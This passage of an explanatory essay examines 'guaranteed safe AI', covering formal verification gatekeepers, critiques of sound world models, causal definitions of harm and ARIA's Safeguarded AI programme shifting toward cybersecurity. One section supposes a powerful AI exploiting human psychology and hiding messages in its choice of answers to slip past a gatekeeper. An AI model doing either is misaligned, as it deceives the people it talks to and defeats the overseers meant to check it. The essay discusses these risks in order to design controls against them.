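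They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to model the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because such an AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan that might work. The AI's model could also be a neural network that nobody can read.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the framework took shape and turned down an offer of co-authorship. He thinks formal tools can usefully complement current practice, but he called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful for this purpose. He also saw a contradiction in adding anomaly monitors, which would be pointless if safety were really guaranteed. The defenders have a good answer to this second objection, which is that the guarantee depends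 on the model and a monitor detects signs that the model has failed, as in the proof about following distances. His complaint applies better to the word "guaranteed", which most people will not take to mean "guaranteed if our model is right".

His first point is empirical, and examples could settle it. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The researchers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat many human players. But as she says, nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber, so the example doesn't show that a sound model can be useful, only that a crude one can. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet. A defender replied that the framework was less than a year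 old and that nobody had promised major projects so soon.

Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems but not with modelling, at least until it was far beyond human level. The prediction about proofs has held up well, as the verification of Signal shows, but the one about modelling is less certain. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models, suggest corrections and search for counterexamples while people audit the result. This should make models easier to build and catch many omissions. It doesn't establish that a model is sound, for the same reason that asking a language model for missing causes doesn't prove that a list of causes is complete.

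### Harm and human psychology

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition of harm based on causal models. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a *default* level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a robot gives a patient a drug that leaves her at 0.4 on a scale of well-being from 0 to 1, when another drug would have left her at 0.8. If the default is 0.6, the robot harmed her. If the default is 0.3 because she was already very ill, it did not. The definition is exact, but the result depends on the default, which somebody has to choose for every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that using it in a complex model would be challenging.

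Ammann would usually avoid defining harm and instead have engineers mark out states that a particular system must not enter, such as an unsafe voltage in a power grid. This is practical where the dangerous states are well understood, but much harder for an AI that acts on the internet. Another critic gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests and triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Engineers can prove that a program protects itself from attack and still be unable to write a formula stating that it damages nothing elsewhere.

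People are the hardest part of the environment to bound. Ammann wrote that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A critic then asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything a person might do. Listing possible behaviours works for a pedestrian, who can move only so fast in any direction. It is harder to list what a person might do after talking with a very persuasive AI. If the model allows only a few responses, it may be unsound. If it allows any response, the verifier can't rule out any harm the person is able to cause, and the gatekeeper has to block every message. A backup controller also can't undo a conversation that has already taken place.

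Ammann proposes restricting what the AI can communicate. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can give or withhold that answer, but it can't choose its wording to influence anyone or hide a message. If a task has 1,000 acceptable answers, the choice between them can carry about ten bits of hidden information, and designers could limit that amount. This works for some mathematical and engineering problems, but it rules out advice, teaching and most writing, where there are countless good answers and the wording matters.

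She accepts that natural language is too open for this approach, so she doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that people understand scientifically and in which individual choices average out. She also limits it to AI that can't discover new physics, because an AI that discovered new physics might act through effects the model leaves out.

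This is a reasonable proposal, but accepting it means conceding much of Hatfield-Dodds's argument. He had complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to show why it matters. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together protect a large part of society, and that secure infrastructure would limit what a hostile AI could do. That may well be true, but it is an argument for making the world more resistant to unsafe AI rather than for proving that the AI is safe.

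### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has tried to put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59m. Work began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine-learning systems that could use them, and applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. ARIA hoped that successful applications would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

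In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial laboratories would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to fund. Selection of a specialist team was already under way, but he thought he would more likely than not choose nobody. When a colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, he quickly agreed.

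ARIA then cancelled a planned call for further applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became technical adviser. In May 2026 Ammann set out a new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, in which she explained that £18m had moved from machine learning to the tools. She wrote that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA adds that the original plan had wrongly assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available.

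ARIA's move to software is poor evidence about whether open-world modelling is possible. The move would make sense if ARIA had found the physical world too hard to model, since software is the area where engineers can come closest to listing everything that matters. But ARIA doesn't give this as a reason, and other facts count against it. The agency let its existing projects in physical systems run to completion and considered extending a few. The team on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. The new thesis still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. In the interview, Dalrymple said he preferred software partly because its feedback loops are much faster. The programme will now test open-world modelling less directly and later than planned.

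The thesis acknowledges some of the difficulties. It proposes a common language for models that mix software, continuous motion, chance and Knightian uncertainty. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann says verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. That is a large concession, because a consistent model can be entirely wrong. She also says the benefit of AI assistance depends on how well-aligned and reliable the assistants are. People who use AI to draft a model or a specification have to place some trust in it, which they don't have to do when it writes proofs.

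### Whose preferences go into the specification

One part of the new programme deals with values directly. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people express what they want, as well as knowledge they find hard to put into words, and that show them edge cases and counterexamples before they approve a rule. Such tools might have caught the flaw that kept the smart home from evacuating anyone in a fire.

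People will still disagree, so the programme also funds research on combining preferences. It is looking for ways to let different groups deliberate about acceptable risks, and for bargaining formulas that work even when information about people's preferences is incomplete. Suppose a grid operator has to choose between two plans for a cold winter, and each group rates how much better off a plan would leave it than no agreement:

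| Plan | Gain to factories | Gain to households | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Adding the gains favours plan A, while multiplying them, as the mathematician John Nash proposed, favours plan B. Either formula gives an exact answer that a verifier could use, but choosing between them is a judgement about fairness. People can also dispute the numbers, since a group can exaggerate how much it cares. Ammann sets the modest standard that specifications should be "defensibly close" to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. This describes a political process that can go better or worse and may not end in agreement.

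Someone also has to choose the baseline for judging harm. The thesis suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Like the softbot's rule against disturbing files, this stops the AI from making things worse but doesn't require it to help. That may be enough for a program that schedules deliveries, but a controller that keeps a power grid running can cause a blackout by doing nothing.

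These questions are less pressing in cybersecurity, where nearly everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to take over a phone. ARIA still had applications funding to allocate when Ammann wrote the thesis, and has since put £22m into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents. ARIA's page reports no results from the projects yet, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
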